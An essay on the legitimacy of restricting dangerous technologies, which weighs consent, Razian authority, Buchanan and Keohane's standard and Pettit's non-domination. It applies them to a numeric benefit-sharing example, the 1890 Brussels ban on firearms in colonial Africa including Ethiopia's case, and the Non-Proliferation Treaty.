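# Restricting Dangerous Technology When Powerful States Decide Who May Have It

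## The question and the standards for judging a restriction

Governments have restricted the spread of technologies that can do great harm, including nuclear weapons, nerve gas, certain viruses and the most powerful computer chips. In June 2026, the United States issued an order restricting two artificial intelligence (AI) models. A restriction may be a treaty, a licensing law, an embargo or an air raid. Every restriction divides states into restricting states, which withhold the technology from others or enforce a ban on it, and excluded states, which have to go without it whether or not they agreed to.

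Restricting a dangerous technology can make everyone safer, because misuse and accidents become more likely as more actors hold it, and the harm may cross borders. But the states able to stop the spread are mostly those that already have the technology, and restriction also protects their military lead or their market. Concern for safety and the desire to keep an advantage lead to the same policy, so an outsider often cannot tell from the policy alone which motive produced it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, five states may have nuclear weapons and the other members have promised never to acquire them. A government outside the five can fully accept the danger of nuclear war and still wonder whether the treaty is meant to reduce that danger or to preserve the five states' advantage.

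An interested party may be right. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may be correct that a patient needs one. But the patient can get a second opinion or refuse the operation, while states excluded from a technology often have no similar options.

### How states withhold a technology

The most common tool is the export control, a law requiring government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. The exporter applies for a licence, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. For example, a fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax. The legal duty usually falls on the seller, but the buyer abroad bears much of the burden and has no vote in the country that wrote the law.

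An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by hand. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and suitable machines can run the model without the developer's help, and the developer has no practical way to get the copy back. Most users instead send requests over the internet to the developer's machines, and the developer can cut them off. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. A government can therefore restrict the sale of chips, the release of weights or users' access to the developer's machines.

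### Legal, effective, fair, rightful

Arguments about restrictions tend to treat four separate questions as one: whether the restriction is legal, effective, and fair, and whether the state had the right to impose it.

Legality is the narrowest of these standards. Roughly, international law binds a state to the treaties it has joined, to customs that states generally follow and regard as law, and to a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery. A state that never joined a treaty against a technology usually has no treaty duty to forgo it. Other states may usually forbid their own companies to export the technology, unless they have promised otherwise in a trade agreement. Both sides of a dispute over a restriction may therefore be acting lawfully.

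Whether a restriction works is a question of fact. It works if it stops the technology from spreading, or slows the spread enough to matter. Fairness concerns how the gains and burdens are distributed, and legitimacy concerns whether a person or body has the right to make and enforce a rule for others. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) gives the most useful account of how legitimacy differs from the other two standards. People sometimes call an institution legitimate when they mean that most people believe it has the right to rule, but Buchanan and Keohane are concerned with whether it really has that right. If it does, those under it have a reason to comply that does not depend on liking the particular rule, which philosophers call a content-independent reason. For example, a club member who agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even the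 ones she dislikes.

Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons why an institution need not be just to have the right to rule. People disagree so deeply about justice that hardly any institution would win general support if it had to be just, and progress towards justice needs working institutions, which must start out imperfect. Legitimacy is thus a lower standard than justice. It also differs from self-interest, since an institution can serve a state's interests without having any right to command it.

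One objection to judging export controls by standards of legitimacy is that a state refusing to sell its own goods does not rule anyone, just as a shopkeeper who will not sell someone a knife has not given an order. The objection has some force, but it weakens if there is only one shop in the world, and weakens further if the shopkeeper forbids everyone else to sell knives or breaks into the customer's garage to smash the forge. Restrictions on technology range from simple refusals to sell to this kind of forcible prevention. The closer a restriction comes to preventing others from making or buying the technology anywhere, the more the state imposing it needs a right to rule and not just a right to keep its own property.

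### Bostrom's case for restriction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the broadest argument that some technologies call for global control. Bostrom pictures invention as humanity drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

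His main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In real history, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both happen to be very hard to produce, so governments can control bombs by controlling materials. If bombs were easy to make, governments would have only desperate options. They could ban research in nuclear physics, but displaced students would guess the secret and scientists abroad would find it independently. They could confiscate glass and batteries and search homes for them, but some people would still have a hidden supply, and a few of them would use it.

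Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

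Bostrom also distinguishes several ways a technology could cause devastation, and the differences matter a good deal in deciding who should restrict whom. In the "easy nukes" scenario, too many people gain the means of mass destruction, and the obvious remedy is to keep the technology from spreading. In "safe first strike", only powerful states have the weapon, but whoever strikes first escapes retaliation, so each has an incentive to attack. Keeping the weapon from everyone else does not reduce that danger. In a third type, a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. In the fourth, the hidden accident, even well-coordinated people go ahead because they have misjudged the risk. An argument for restriction based on the first type does not automatically apply to the others, though restricting states have some interest in speaking as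 if it did.

Bostrom thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be ruinous. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but sees this as a way to buy time. He thinks only two remedies are general enough. One is policing so thorough that it stops nearly every attempt at mass destruction before it happens. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone around the neck, monitored by software, and estimates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to compel states. If a single release of some pathogen could kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger all the others, and he thinks they would have grounds for complaint.

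Bostrom's brief answer to the question of who should do the compelling is rather startling. As far as the hypothesis goes, he writes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in a dire emergency would in theory suffice, and the capacity to stabilise the world need not work by fully legitimate means. He is describing what would avert disaster, not endorsing it. He also lists the dangers of such power, including despots secure from rebellion and a captured world government with no rivals left to show a better way, but he declines to say whether the dangers outweigh the benefits. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

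The argument does give one reason not to wait for agreement. Treaties take years or decades, and a single holdout can delay them, whereas a new danger might leave only days to respond. If so, somebody has to be ready to act before everyone has consented, but the argument gives no reason to think it should be the strongest state.

### Consent

The simplest answer to the question of right is that a rule binds a state that agreed to it. International law already broadly works this way, as the philosophers Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* (2025). Requiring consent appeals to small states because it stops large ones from legislating for them. A state that freely gave up a technology also has a weaker complaint than one that lost access to it without agreeing.

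A weak state's consent to a restriction may not be free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that failure to agree usually hurts poor states much more than rich ones, and that rich states send bigger and better-equipped teams to the negotiations. Buchanan and Keohane make the same point about the World Trade Organization: a weak democratic country that would suffer badly outside it hardly joins voluntarily. A government that signs a treaty because its access to reactors, loans or chips depends on signing is in a similar position. Its consent also may not represent its population. Many governments abuse their own citizens, and a government that lacks legitimacy cannot make a treaty legitimate by signing it.

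If a restriction needs every state's consent, any government can block it for a bad reason or for no reason, and with dangerous technology, the government that most wants the weapon is the least likely to agree. Buchanan and Keohane consider the reply that a universal veto at least protects weak states. They think this protection isn't worth giving tyrannies a veto too. They add that weak states are a majority in multilateral bodies and have less to fear from strong states acting within those bodies than outside them. This last point counts against unilateral restrictions at least as much as against the veto.

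The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair proposed by Christiano. On his account, international institutions are legitimate to the extent that highly representative states consented to them after fair negotiation, provided that the institutions do not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. A refusal to consent deserves respect unless it is unreasonable or irrational. This seems a clear improvement, but the result depends on who decides that a refusal is unreasonable, and a restricting state will easily reach that judgement about a rival. Fair negotiation is also rare, and the encyclopedia accepts that the present international system is therefore not very legitimate by this standard, though it may have some legitimacy.

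### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority must serve the people under it. The normal way to justify authority over someone is to show that they would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by relying on their own judgement.

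Suppose a country's health ministry has no high-security laboratory. It already has good reason not to start an epidemic. If an international panel of virologists knows far better than the ministry which experiments could start one, the ministry will do better by following the panel's list of dangerous experiments than by deciding case by case. The panel's instruction then replaces some of the ministry's weighing of reasons, and Raz calls a reason that works this way exclusionary. This holds whether or not the ministry has agreed to it, which makes the service conception attractive to anyone worried about states that refuse to agree.

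On Raz's view, authority extends only to matters where it is better to get the answer right than to decide for oneself, as Antoinette Scherz explains in *You Can’t Tell Me What to Do!*, which applies the view to states. Scherz goes further than Raz and argues that reasons about a state's own good cannot ground authority over it, although reasons about what it owes to its own citizens and to people elsewhere can. On her account, the risk that a country would harm only itself is no basis for denying it a technology, but the danger to its neighbours may be. Raz's argument also supports only the part of a restriction that really serves the excluded state's reasons. If a restricting state draws the line a little tighter than safety needs in order to protect its lead, the argument does not justify the extra tightness.

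The main weakness of Raz's account is that people disagree about what the reasons are. Scherz points out that under ordinary political conditions reasonable people dispute which values are at stake and how to pursue them, so appealing to the true reasons settles little. Raz saw a version of this problem, and Scherz quotes him as holding that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", because people can hardly rely on an authority they have no way to recognise. An excluded government that is told only that the danger is real and the evidence is secret has no way to tell whether the authority restricting it is legitimate.

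Other critics think Raz bases authority on the wrong thing altogether. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz supplies reasons of the wrong kind. For example, a neighbour who understands pensions may give advice that anyone would be wise to take, and still have no standing to issue orders about it. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A milder objection, which Raz discusses at length, is that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps consent or membership of a community. This objection is stronger between countries than within one, because the citizens of an excluded state do not belong to the community whose officials are deciding for them.

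### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard that could be used now to judge bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. They reject consent as sufficient. They also reject the demand that such bodies be democratic in the way a state can be, because the world has no common public and no political structure through which one could govern them. They instead propose the Complex Standard, which has several parts.

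It begins with a presumption that the institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, which they take to mean at least violations of the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also show integrity, meaning no glaring gap between what it professes and what it does. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund of the 1990s, which applied its lending conditions more loosely to countries with powerful patrons.

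Outsiders can rarely check all this for themselves, so the standard also requires an institution to give public reasons for its important decisions and release the information critics need to test them. It must also let people contest the terms on which it answers for its conduct, including to whom it answers. They say the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the engine, so the buyer may fairly assume the worst. Except for the demand for information, each of these tests counts toward legitimacy but is not strictly required. An institution that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it is willing to improve.

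The integrity test is probably the most useful part for judging restrictions on technology, because people can apply it without knowing officials' motives. If officials defend a control on safety grounds but it restricts a harmless commercial rival more than a reckless ally, anyone can see that its effect doesn't match the stated reason.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for multilateral bodies that states create and can leave. A state acting alone has no members who could withdraw their consent. It answers to its own voters, and Buchanan and Keohane stress that democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. Parts of the standard can still be applied to a single government, such as publishing its reasons or accepting outside review, but meeting those parts does not mean meeting the whole. Secrecy is a second problem. In Bostrom's imaginary history, the government cannot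 explain its ban on physics without spreading the dangerous idea. Buchanan and Keohane call for a very strong but rebuttable presumption of openness, which leaves room for an exception, but the exception would cover the claim of danger, which is what excluded states most need to check.

They also concede that respect for basic rights does not resolve the common complaint that rich countries dominate these institutions and take more than their share of the benefits. They leave that complaint to continuing public argument, which offers limited help to a state that is losing out in the meantime.

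### Freedom from domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit begins with that complaint. In the republican tradition he works in, domination means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it does not. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Nobody beats or hinders the slave, but his every comfort depends on the master's mood, and he learns to watch it. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit extends the idea to relations between states. He argues for a world in which no people is dominated by its own state, another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation.

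In Pettit's sense, a state that supplies every chip its neighbour uses, and could stop at a day's notice for any reason, dominates the neighbour even while it keeps supplying chips on generous terms. A count of gains and losses misses this domination. Fixed criteria, a duty to give reasons and an independent appeals body would partly remedy it by taking the decision out of the supplier's discretion. A strict rule that the restricting state cannot bend might therefore leave an excluded state freer, in Pettit's sense, than a lenient rule that it can bend.

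The weakness of freedom from domination as a standard is that it counts against both restricting a technology and letting it spread. A state that acquires a decisive weapon can dominate its neighbours with it, so letting the technology spread may only change which state dominates. But a power able to impose its will on any country in an emergency, which Bostrom thinks the worst dangers might require, comes close to being a dominating power by definition. Checks slow enough to prevent abuse of that power might be too slow to prevent the disaster, and the standard does not obviously offer a way to weigh the risk of abuse against the risk of disaster. It can also be hard to identify who is dominating. A country may be shut out of a technology because the factories, patents and trained engineers have accumulated elsewhere over decades, without anyone having decided to exclude it.

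### Three states and a payment

An invented example, in arbitrary units, shows that these questions can have different answers. Three states face a shared danger from some technology, and a restriction would lower it by an amount worth 10 to each of them. State A, which has the technology and imposes the restriction, gains a further 5 because it keeps its lead. Its ally B loses nothing. State C is excluded and loses 25 in uses it must forgo, such as medicines or industry. In a second version, A also pays C 12 and B pays C 8.

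| | Lower risk | Advantage or loss | Result without payment | Payment | Result with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, restricting state | +10 | +5 | +15 | −12 | +3 |
| B, ally | +10 | 0 | +10 | −8 | +2 |
| C, excluded state | +10 | −25 | −15 | +20 | +5 |
| Total | +30 | −20 | +10 | 0 | +10 |

Without the payment, the three states together gain 10, but C loses 15. A defender of the restriction can accurately cite the combined gain, and a critic can accurately cite C's loss.

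The example also shows exactly when A's interests conflict with the group's. If the lower risk is worth *r* to each state instead of 10, the total is 3*r* + 5 − 25, or 3*r* − 20, which is above zero only when *r* is more than about 6.7. A's own result is *r* + 5, which is above zero even if *r* is zero. So when the danger is small, with *r* anywhere from 0 to about 6.7, A gains from a restriction that leaves the three states worse off as a group. A's eagerness to restrict is therefore no evidence of how large *r* is, even though A has the technology and so is quite likely to know more about *r* than anyone else.

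The payment in the second version is benefit-sharing, which means giving those who accept a restriction part of the gains from the restricted technology. Any sum between 15 and 25 can leave all three states better off, because C needs more than 15 to gain overall and A and B together have 25 to give. With a payment of 20, every state gains and C gains most, so C has little reason left to object to the distribution.

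C still had no say. A chose the restriction, estimated the danger and set the price. If C thinks the lower risk is worth only 4 to it, its own sum is 4 − 25 + 20, a loss of 1, and the arrangement doesn't oblige A to listen. A could also save 12 a round by stopping the payment, and C, having given up the technology, might have no way to object. A can therefore divide the gains fairly without having the right to impose the rule.

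Asking C beforehand would solve part of this problem. But if the restriction cannot go ahead without C's signature, C can hold out for almost the whole 25. C would then end up with nearly 10, while A and B, whose money makes the deal possible, would end up with almost nothing.

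## The ban on modern firearms in colonial Africa, 1890

In July 1890, seventeen governments agreed in Brussels to keep modern firearms out of most of Africa. The ban was part of the General Act of the Brussels Conference, a treaty of a hundred articles, most of them about the slave trade. The governments hardly consulted the people they meant to disarm and offered them no payment, but they had a serious humanitarian argument, because armed raiders in the African interior were still capturing people and selling them as slaves.

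### What the powers banned

The zone stretched from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean and from 20 degrees north of the equator, in the Sahara, to 22 degrees south, near the northern border of present-day South Africa. According to the text in govinfo's *General Act—Slave Trade*, the powers prohibited the import of firearms, "especially of rifles and improved weapons", and ammunition into the zone, with some licensed exceptions.

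Importers had to deposit every gun in a public warehouse, at their own cost and risk, and could take nothing out without the government's permission. Officials had to refuse permission for rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders, along with their parts and cartridges. A breech-loader is loaded at the rear of the barrel, so a soldier can fire it several times faster than a musket loaded from the muzzle. Dealers could still sell common gunpowder and smooth-bored flintlocks, muskets that European armies had given up decades earlier. Local authorities chose the districts where dealers could sell these guns and powder, and had to exclude any district where the slave trade went on.

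Governments could arm their own troops and police as they liked. A private person could have a modern rifle if he gave "sufficient guarantees" not to pass it on, and a traveller could have one if his government declared that it was for self-defence. Officials stamped each of these guns and gave the owner a five-year permit, which they could revoke for misuse. These clauses do not mention race, but colonial officials decided whose guarantees were sufficient. Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, describes the period's arms control as a way of deciding which grades of people could own, trade and use which grades of weapon.

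A member that held the coast normally had to let arms through to another member's inland territory if the inland government certified that they were for its own forces or certain other approved users. This clause later mattered a good deal to Ethiopia. The scheme was to run for twelve years, and then for two more at a time unless a member gave notice to end it or asked for changes.

### Who had a say

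The signatories were twelve European states, the United States, the Ottoman Empire, Persia, Zanzibar and the Congo state, which was the personal possession of King Leopold II of Belgium. The Sultan of Zanzibar was the only signatory ruler who lived in Africa, and he sent no delegate of his own. Sir John Kirk of Britain and William Goehring of Germany signed for him as well as for their own countries. The day before the signing, Britain and Germany had concluded an agreement in which Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar.

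Other states could join later, but the signatories reserved the right to set conditions. The ban therefore had almost no legitimate authority over the people it disarmed, if such authority depends on consent.

### Slave raids and colonial armies

To justify the ban, the signatories declared in the treaty that experience had shown that firearms played a "pernicious and preponderating part" in the slave trade and in wars between African peoples, and that those peoples could not survive without restrictions on the gun trade.

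Zanzibar, the main port of entry to East Africa, imported about 23,000 guns in 1859–60 and between 80,000 and 100,000 in 1888, according to *Firearms in the East African Hinterland and Their Impact on the Military* (Pawełczak, 2025). Many went inland with the caravans that traded in ivory and slaves. Most were old or badly made, and some reportedly fell apart after four or five shots. The historian Richard Reid argues that guns in the region brought their owners prestige more than military power, but Pawełczak finds that most societies within about 400 kilometres of the coast adopted them for war.

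Modern firearms threatened the colonial powers. In 1888 an uprising against German rule began on the East African coast, and one of its leaders, Bwana Heri, defended his fortress mainly with breech-loaders. European navies blockaded the coast in 1888 and 1889. Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, traces the ban agreed at the Brussels conference to these events. The German government, which had to consider both its gun exports and its own security, drafted the controls, and the conference adopted most of the draft. Brahm concludes that the ban served the joint interests of the empires dividing up the continent.

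British motives were mixed too. Cooper, in *Submission to Committees on Arms Export Controls*, written for a British parliamentary inquiry, credits a Europe-wide campaign by people with ethical concerns about the colonised, but thinks worries about security and prosperity did as much to win the British government's support. He quotes a colonial official who did not want the "pacification" of Africa to go ahead against a huge population, most of them probably armed with "first-class breech-loading rifles".

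The treaty's programme against slavery could also reflect either a sincere wish to end the trade or a wish to justify colonial occupation. It lists seven means of stopping the trade: colonial administration, fortified stations, roads and railways, steamboats, telegraph lines, mobile columns of troops and, last, restricting firearms. *Zoning Control (2022)* argues that the Brussels conference in this way supplied a legal justification for the partition of Africa. But a sincere opponent of slavery in 1890 could have believed that only occupation would end the raids, and would have written much the same list.

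### Ethiopia

Ethiopia lay inside the zone, and its emperor, Menelik II, was buying rifles. In 1889 he had signed a treaty of friendship with Italy. The Italian version required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic version only allowed it to. Italy announced a protectorate over Ethiopia, which Menelik disputed, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

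Menelik's standing under the Brussels treaty was just as unclear. Wikipedia's *Brussels Conference Act of 1890* quotes a book that describes Menelik as managing to become part of the treaty, but Ethiopia is not among the signatories. Italy claimed that he had joined through Italy. In 1895 its foreign minister, Baron Blanc, asked the signatories to stop arms from reaching Menelik, in a dispatch that the Italian ambassador in Washington passed to the American government (Fava, in *Baron Fava to Mr. Gresham*). Blanc claimed that Menelik had asked Italy to represent him at Brussels and had approved the decisions in advance. As proof he printed part of a letter from Menelik to the Italian prime minister. In it, Menelik did ask Italy's envoy to speak for him at Brussels, and wrote that he had no objection to reforms by the Christian powers. But in the same sentence, which Blanc used as evidence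 that he had consented to an arms embargo, Menelik begged Italy to make sure that his state was not "deprived of the necessary arms and ammunition".

The outcome of the protectorate dispute determined who could lawfully supply Menelik, because Italy had occupied the Red Sea coast and Ethiopia's arms had to cross foreign territory. If he was a sovereign who had joined the treaty, the coastal powers normally had to let through rifles that he certified for his own army. If he was Italy's dependant, Italy had to issue the certificate. If he had never joined, the treaty didn't oblige him to go without rifles, but it gave him no right of transit, and the signatories were still bound by their promise to one another to keep guns out of the zone.

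Blanc had some evidence for his case against Menelik. He accused Menelik of taking tens of thousands of captives in a campaign against the Wolayta, a southern people, and of collecting a dollar in tax on each slave. Blanc was writing as an enemy, but he cited non-Italian witnesses. A Swiss diplomat's report from Berlin in May 1895 (Roth, *Le Ministre de Suisse à Berlin, A. Roth, au Chef du Département*) shows that German officials accepted that Menelik was tolerating a slave trade. They blamed it entirely on arms smuggled from France and England.

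Menelik got his rifles anyway. Macmillan's history textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* lists his suppliers as Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy, all of which had signed the treaty. Italy sold him large numbers of rifles until relations collapsed, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Some of these sales broke no rule because they came before the treaty took effect in 1892. Çakar describes the career of Sarkis Terzian, a merchant who ran a supply line from Marseille through the French port of Djibouti.

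On 1 March 1896, Menelik's army destroyed an Italian force at Adwa. BlackPast's *The Italo-Abyssinian War (1889-1896)* puts his whole army at 196,000 men, 82,000 of them with modern rifles, and Weapons and Warfare suggests he may have had as many as 100,000 breech-loaders. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence.

The other powers adjusted quickly. In a treaty of May 1897, less than fifteen months after Adwa, Britain agreed to let arms for the emperor cross its territory on the Brussels conditions. In return Menelik, whose own state had been excluded, promised to do all he could to keep arms from the Mahdists, who ruled Sudan and were Britain's enemies. *Treaties between Ethiopia, Britain and France, 1897* (Plaut, 2018) reprints his promise.

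### How well the ban worked

Ethiopia was an extreme case and does not show that the ban generally went unenforced. Cooper argues in a 2018 article that governments implemented the treaty more extensively than historians had recognised, and that they also widely used other laws to keep guns from colonial subjects.

Rivalry between the powers left large gaps in the ban along the Red Sea. France ratified the treaty without the articles on searching ships at sea, which made it harder to stop small trading vessels under the French flag. British officials were still collecting reports on gun-running at Muscat and Aden between about 1903 and 1905 (Qatar Digital Library, *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'*). In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed to exchange lists of authorised vessels each year and to let local officials check one another's small craft in territorial waters (McCormick, *Ambassador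 McCormick to the Secretary of State*). They also agreed to issue permits for arms to Ethiopia only when its government asked for them, naming the recipients and the quantities.

The number of people the ban saved from enslavement is hard to estimate. The ban took effect alongside naval patrols, military posts and colonial conquest, which also affected the slave trade, and there is no comparable region where the powers took these other measures without restricting the gun trade.

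### Motive, pretext and effect

The colonial powers gained from the ban, and at least some of their officials knew it. Whether this made the ban illegitimate depends partly on whether the gain was a motive for the ban or only an effect of it, and on whether the reasons they gave were a pretext. A pretext is a stated reason that moves someone so little, if at all, that they would have made the same rule without it. A minister who says openly that a ban will hinder slavers and also protect his troops has a selfish motive but is not using a pretext.

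A restriction does not seem wrong merely because the states imposing it acted selfishly. John Stuart Mill argued that a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if he hopes for a reward. States seldom pay to enforce a restriction they gain nothing from, so if only disinterested states could enforce restrictions, most dangerous trades would go unrestricted. It is also hard to attribute a single motive to seventeen governments. Denmark, for example, held no territory in the zone and had little to fear from African riflemen.

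A pretext does more damage because people who write a rule for a hidden purpose will shape it to fit that purpose. The rule will then restrict more than the stated danger requires in some places and less in others. Buchanan and Keohane's integrity test can detect this mismatch.

The choice of weapons is ambiguous evidence of whether fighting the slave trade was a pretext for the ban. Most guns in East Africa were old muskets, and the treaty let dealers keep selling the flintlocks among them while it banned the rifles that colonial troops had most reason to fear, which suggests a pretext. But the powers also barred flintlocks from districts with a slave trade, and Pawełczak notes that the owners of the big caravans carried breech-loaders themselves, so a ban on rifles would have hurt some slavers too.

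How the powers enforced the ban is better evidence of their motives than the reasons they gave. If slavery was the real reason, permission to buy rifles should have depended on whether a ruler traded in slaves. Italy armed Menelik while he was a friend and claimed a duty to disarm him only after he rejected the protectorate. Blanc answered that Menelik had kept his promises at first and then relapsed. That might explain Italy's change of mind, but not why European powers agreed in 1897 and 1906 to let Menelik's rifles through, when slavery was still legal in Ethiopia and would remain so for decades.

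Governments that restrict a technology because of a sincere concern about a danger should also loosen the restriction as that danger shrinks. After the First World War, the victors instead drew up a successor to the 1890 ban, the St Germain Convention of 1919, with much stricter limits on sales to areas of imperial concern. A sceptical American official, quoted in Cooper's submission, said its aim was "to diminish the power of resistance of the natives". The convention never came into force, but the European powers informally agreed to apply it in Africa and the Middle East. The campaigners and some of the diplomats were probably sincere about opposing slavery, but the governments' later actions suggest that for several of them it was mostly a pretext.

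A defender of the ban can accept all of this and still argue that people should judge a rule by its effects. If the powers fail to act, their concern does nothing for a villager whom raiders sell. Motives are hard to prove, and reformers who insist on pure ones will usually get nothing. The anti-slavery campaign got its treaty partly because ministers had their own reasons to sign.

This reply refutes the claim that a bad motive always spoils a good rule. But the defender then has to count all the rule's effects, including what happens to people who can no longer defend themselves. A fully effective embargo on Ethiopia might have spared the Wolayta, but it would probably also have let Italy conquer the country. In Leopold's Congo, soldiers whose rifles were exempt from the ban took hostages and killed villagers to make others gather rubber. Motive also matters as evidence about effects. Officials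 had wide discretion over permits and districts, so anyone predicting in 1890 how they would use it had good reason to ask what their governments wanted.

An assessment of the ban should also consider that the powers could have offered any African ruler who gave up slaving the right to import certified rifles for his own forces, as colonial governments could. Britain, France and Italy agreed to something close to this for Ethiopia in 1906, without any condition about slavery. Ten years earlier, Ethiopia under Menelik had defeated Italy at Adwa.

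## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: five states may have nuclear weapons and the rest may not

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It leaves nuclear weapons to five members and offers the others access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every state has joined. The governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to offer something in return, because the states they meant to exclude were sovereign and could refuse to sign. Seventy-eight years earlier, the Brussels powers had offered Africans nothing for going without modern rifles.

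### The bargain

The negotiators used a date to settle which states could keep nuclear weapons. Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, points out that Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it held its first test in 1964, but India, which held its first in 1974, did not. A state's later conduct cannot change its status. An amendment would need the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states, and members have never passed one, as Dombey notes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

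The five nuclear states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear state make them. The rest promise not to make or accept them, and to let international inspectors check that they comply. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Every member agrees in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. A member may leave under Article X on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

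The excluded states fought for Article IV. *Accommodating Nutopia* (Futter and Samuel, 2023) traces their interest to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953, which promised nuclear energy as a benefit for all mankind, and to the conference of Asian and African states at Bandung in 1955. The Bandung communiqué called for the quick creation of an international atomic agency and did not mention non-proliferation. Nigeria, Mexico and Italy proposed what became Article IV in 1966. The Americans and Soviets accepted it partly because China's nuclear test had made them anxious to conclude a treaty before anyone else built a bomb.

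Article VI is vaguer, and members have argued about it ever since. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) sets out the two readings. The nuclear-weapon states can argue that they promised only to negotiate, with no deadline. Most of the others believe that the five promised to disarm. The International Court of Justice came closer to the second reading in 1996, when its judges unanimously agreed that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion and not merely hold them. But that opinion was advisory. The Marshall Islands later sued Britain, India and Pakistan over disarmament, and the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether any of the three had broken a duty.

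France and China, two of the five states allowed nuclear weapons under the treaty, made some of the sharpest early complaints about it. In a note that Dombey quotes, de Gaulle's government objected that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear nations. China saw an unequal treaty that the great powers used to protect their own arsenals, according to the Nautilus Institute's *US Nuclear Weapons Policy Towards China*. Both countries joined only in 1992, as nuclear-weapon states.

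### Inspections

Each non-nuclear member has to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they measure at each site, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb in time for other governments to react. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

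Inspectors who relied on a state's own declarations could miss undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq, a member in apparently good standing, had been running a large secret weapons programme. Since 1997 the agency has therefore asked states to sign a voluntary Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

Even a perfect inspection cannot establish what a government intends. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Fuel for most nuclear power stations needs 3 to 5 per cent, a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce either. A state can therefore build most of what it needs for a weapon while obeying the treaty, and then withdraw from it.

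If the agency's governing board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's five permanent members, and each has a veto.

### The extension of 1995

Article X of the treaty required its members to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given the states without nuclear weapons a regular opportunity to question the five about disarmament and refuse renewal if they were dissatisfied. In 1995 the members instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote.

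Pretorius and Sauer doubt that states agreed to this freely. They cite research by Rebecca Gibbons that attributes the result to American pressure and months of lobbying. About two weeks before the conference, South Africa's diplomats were still preparing to argue for a limited extension. The American government lobbied them through a joint commission led by Vice President Al Gore and Deputy President Thabo Mbeki, and South Africa then helped to persuade other non-aligned states.

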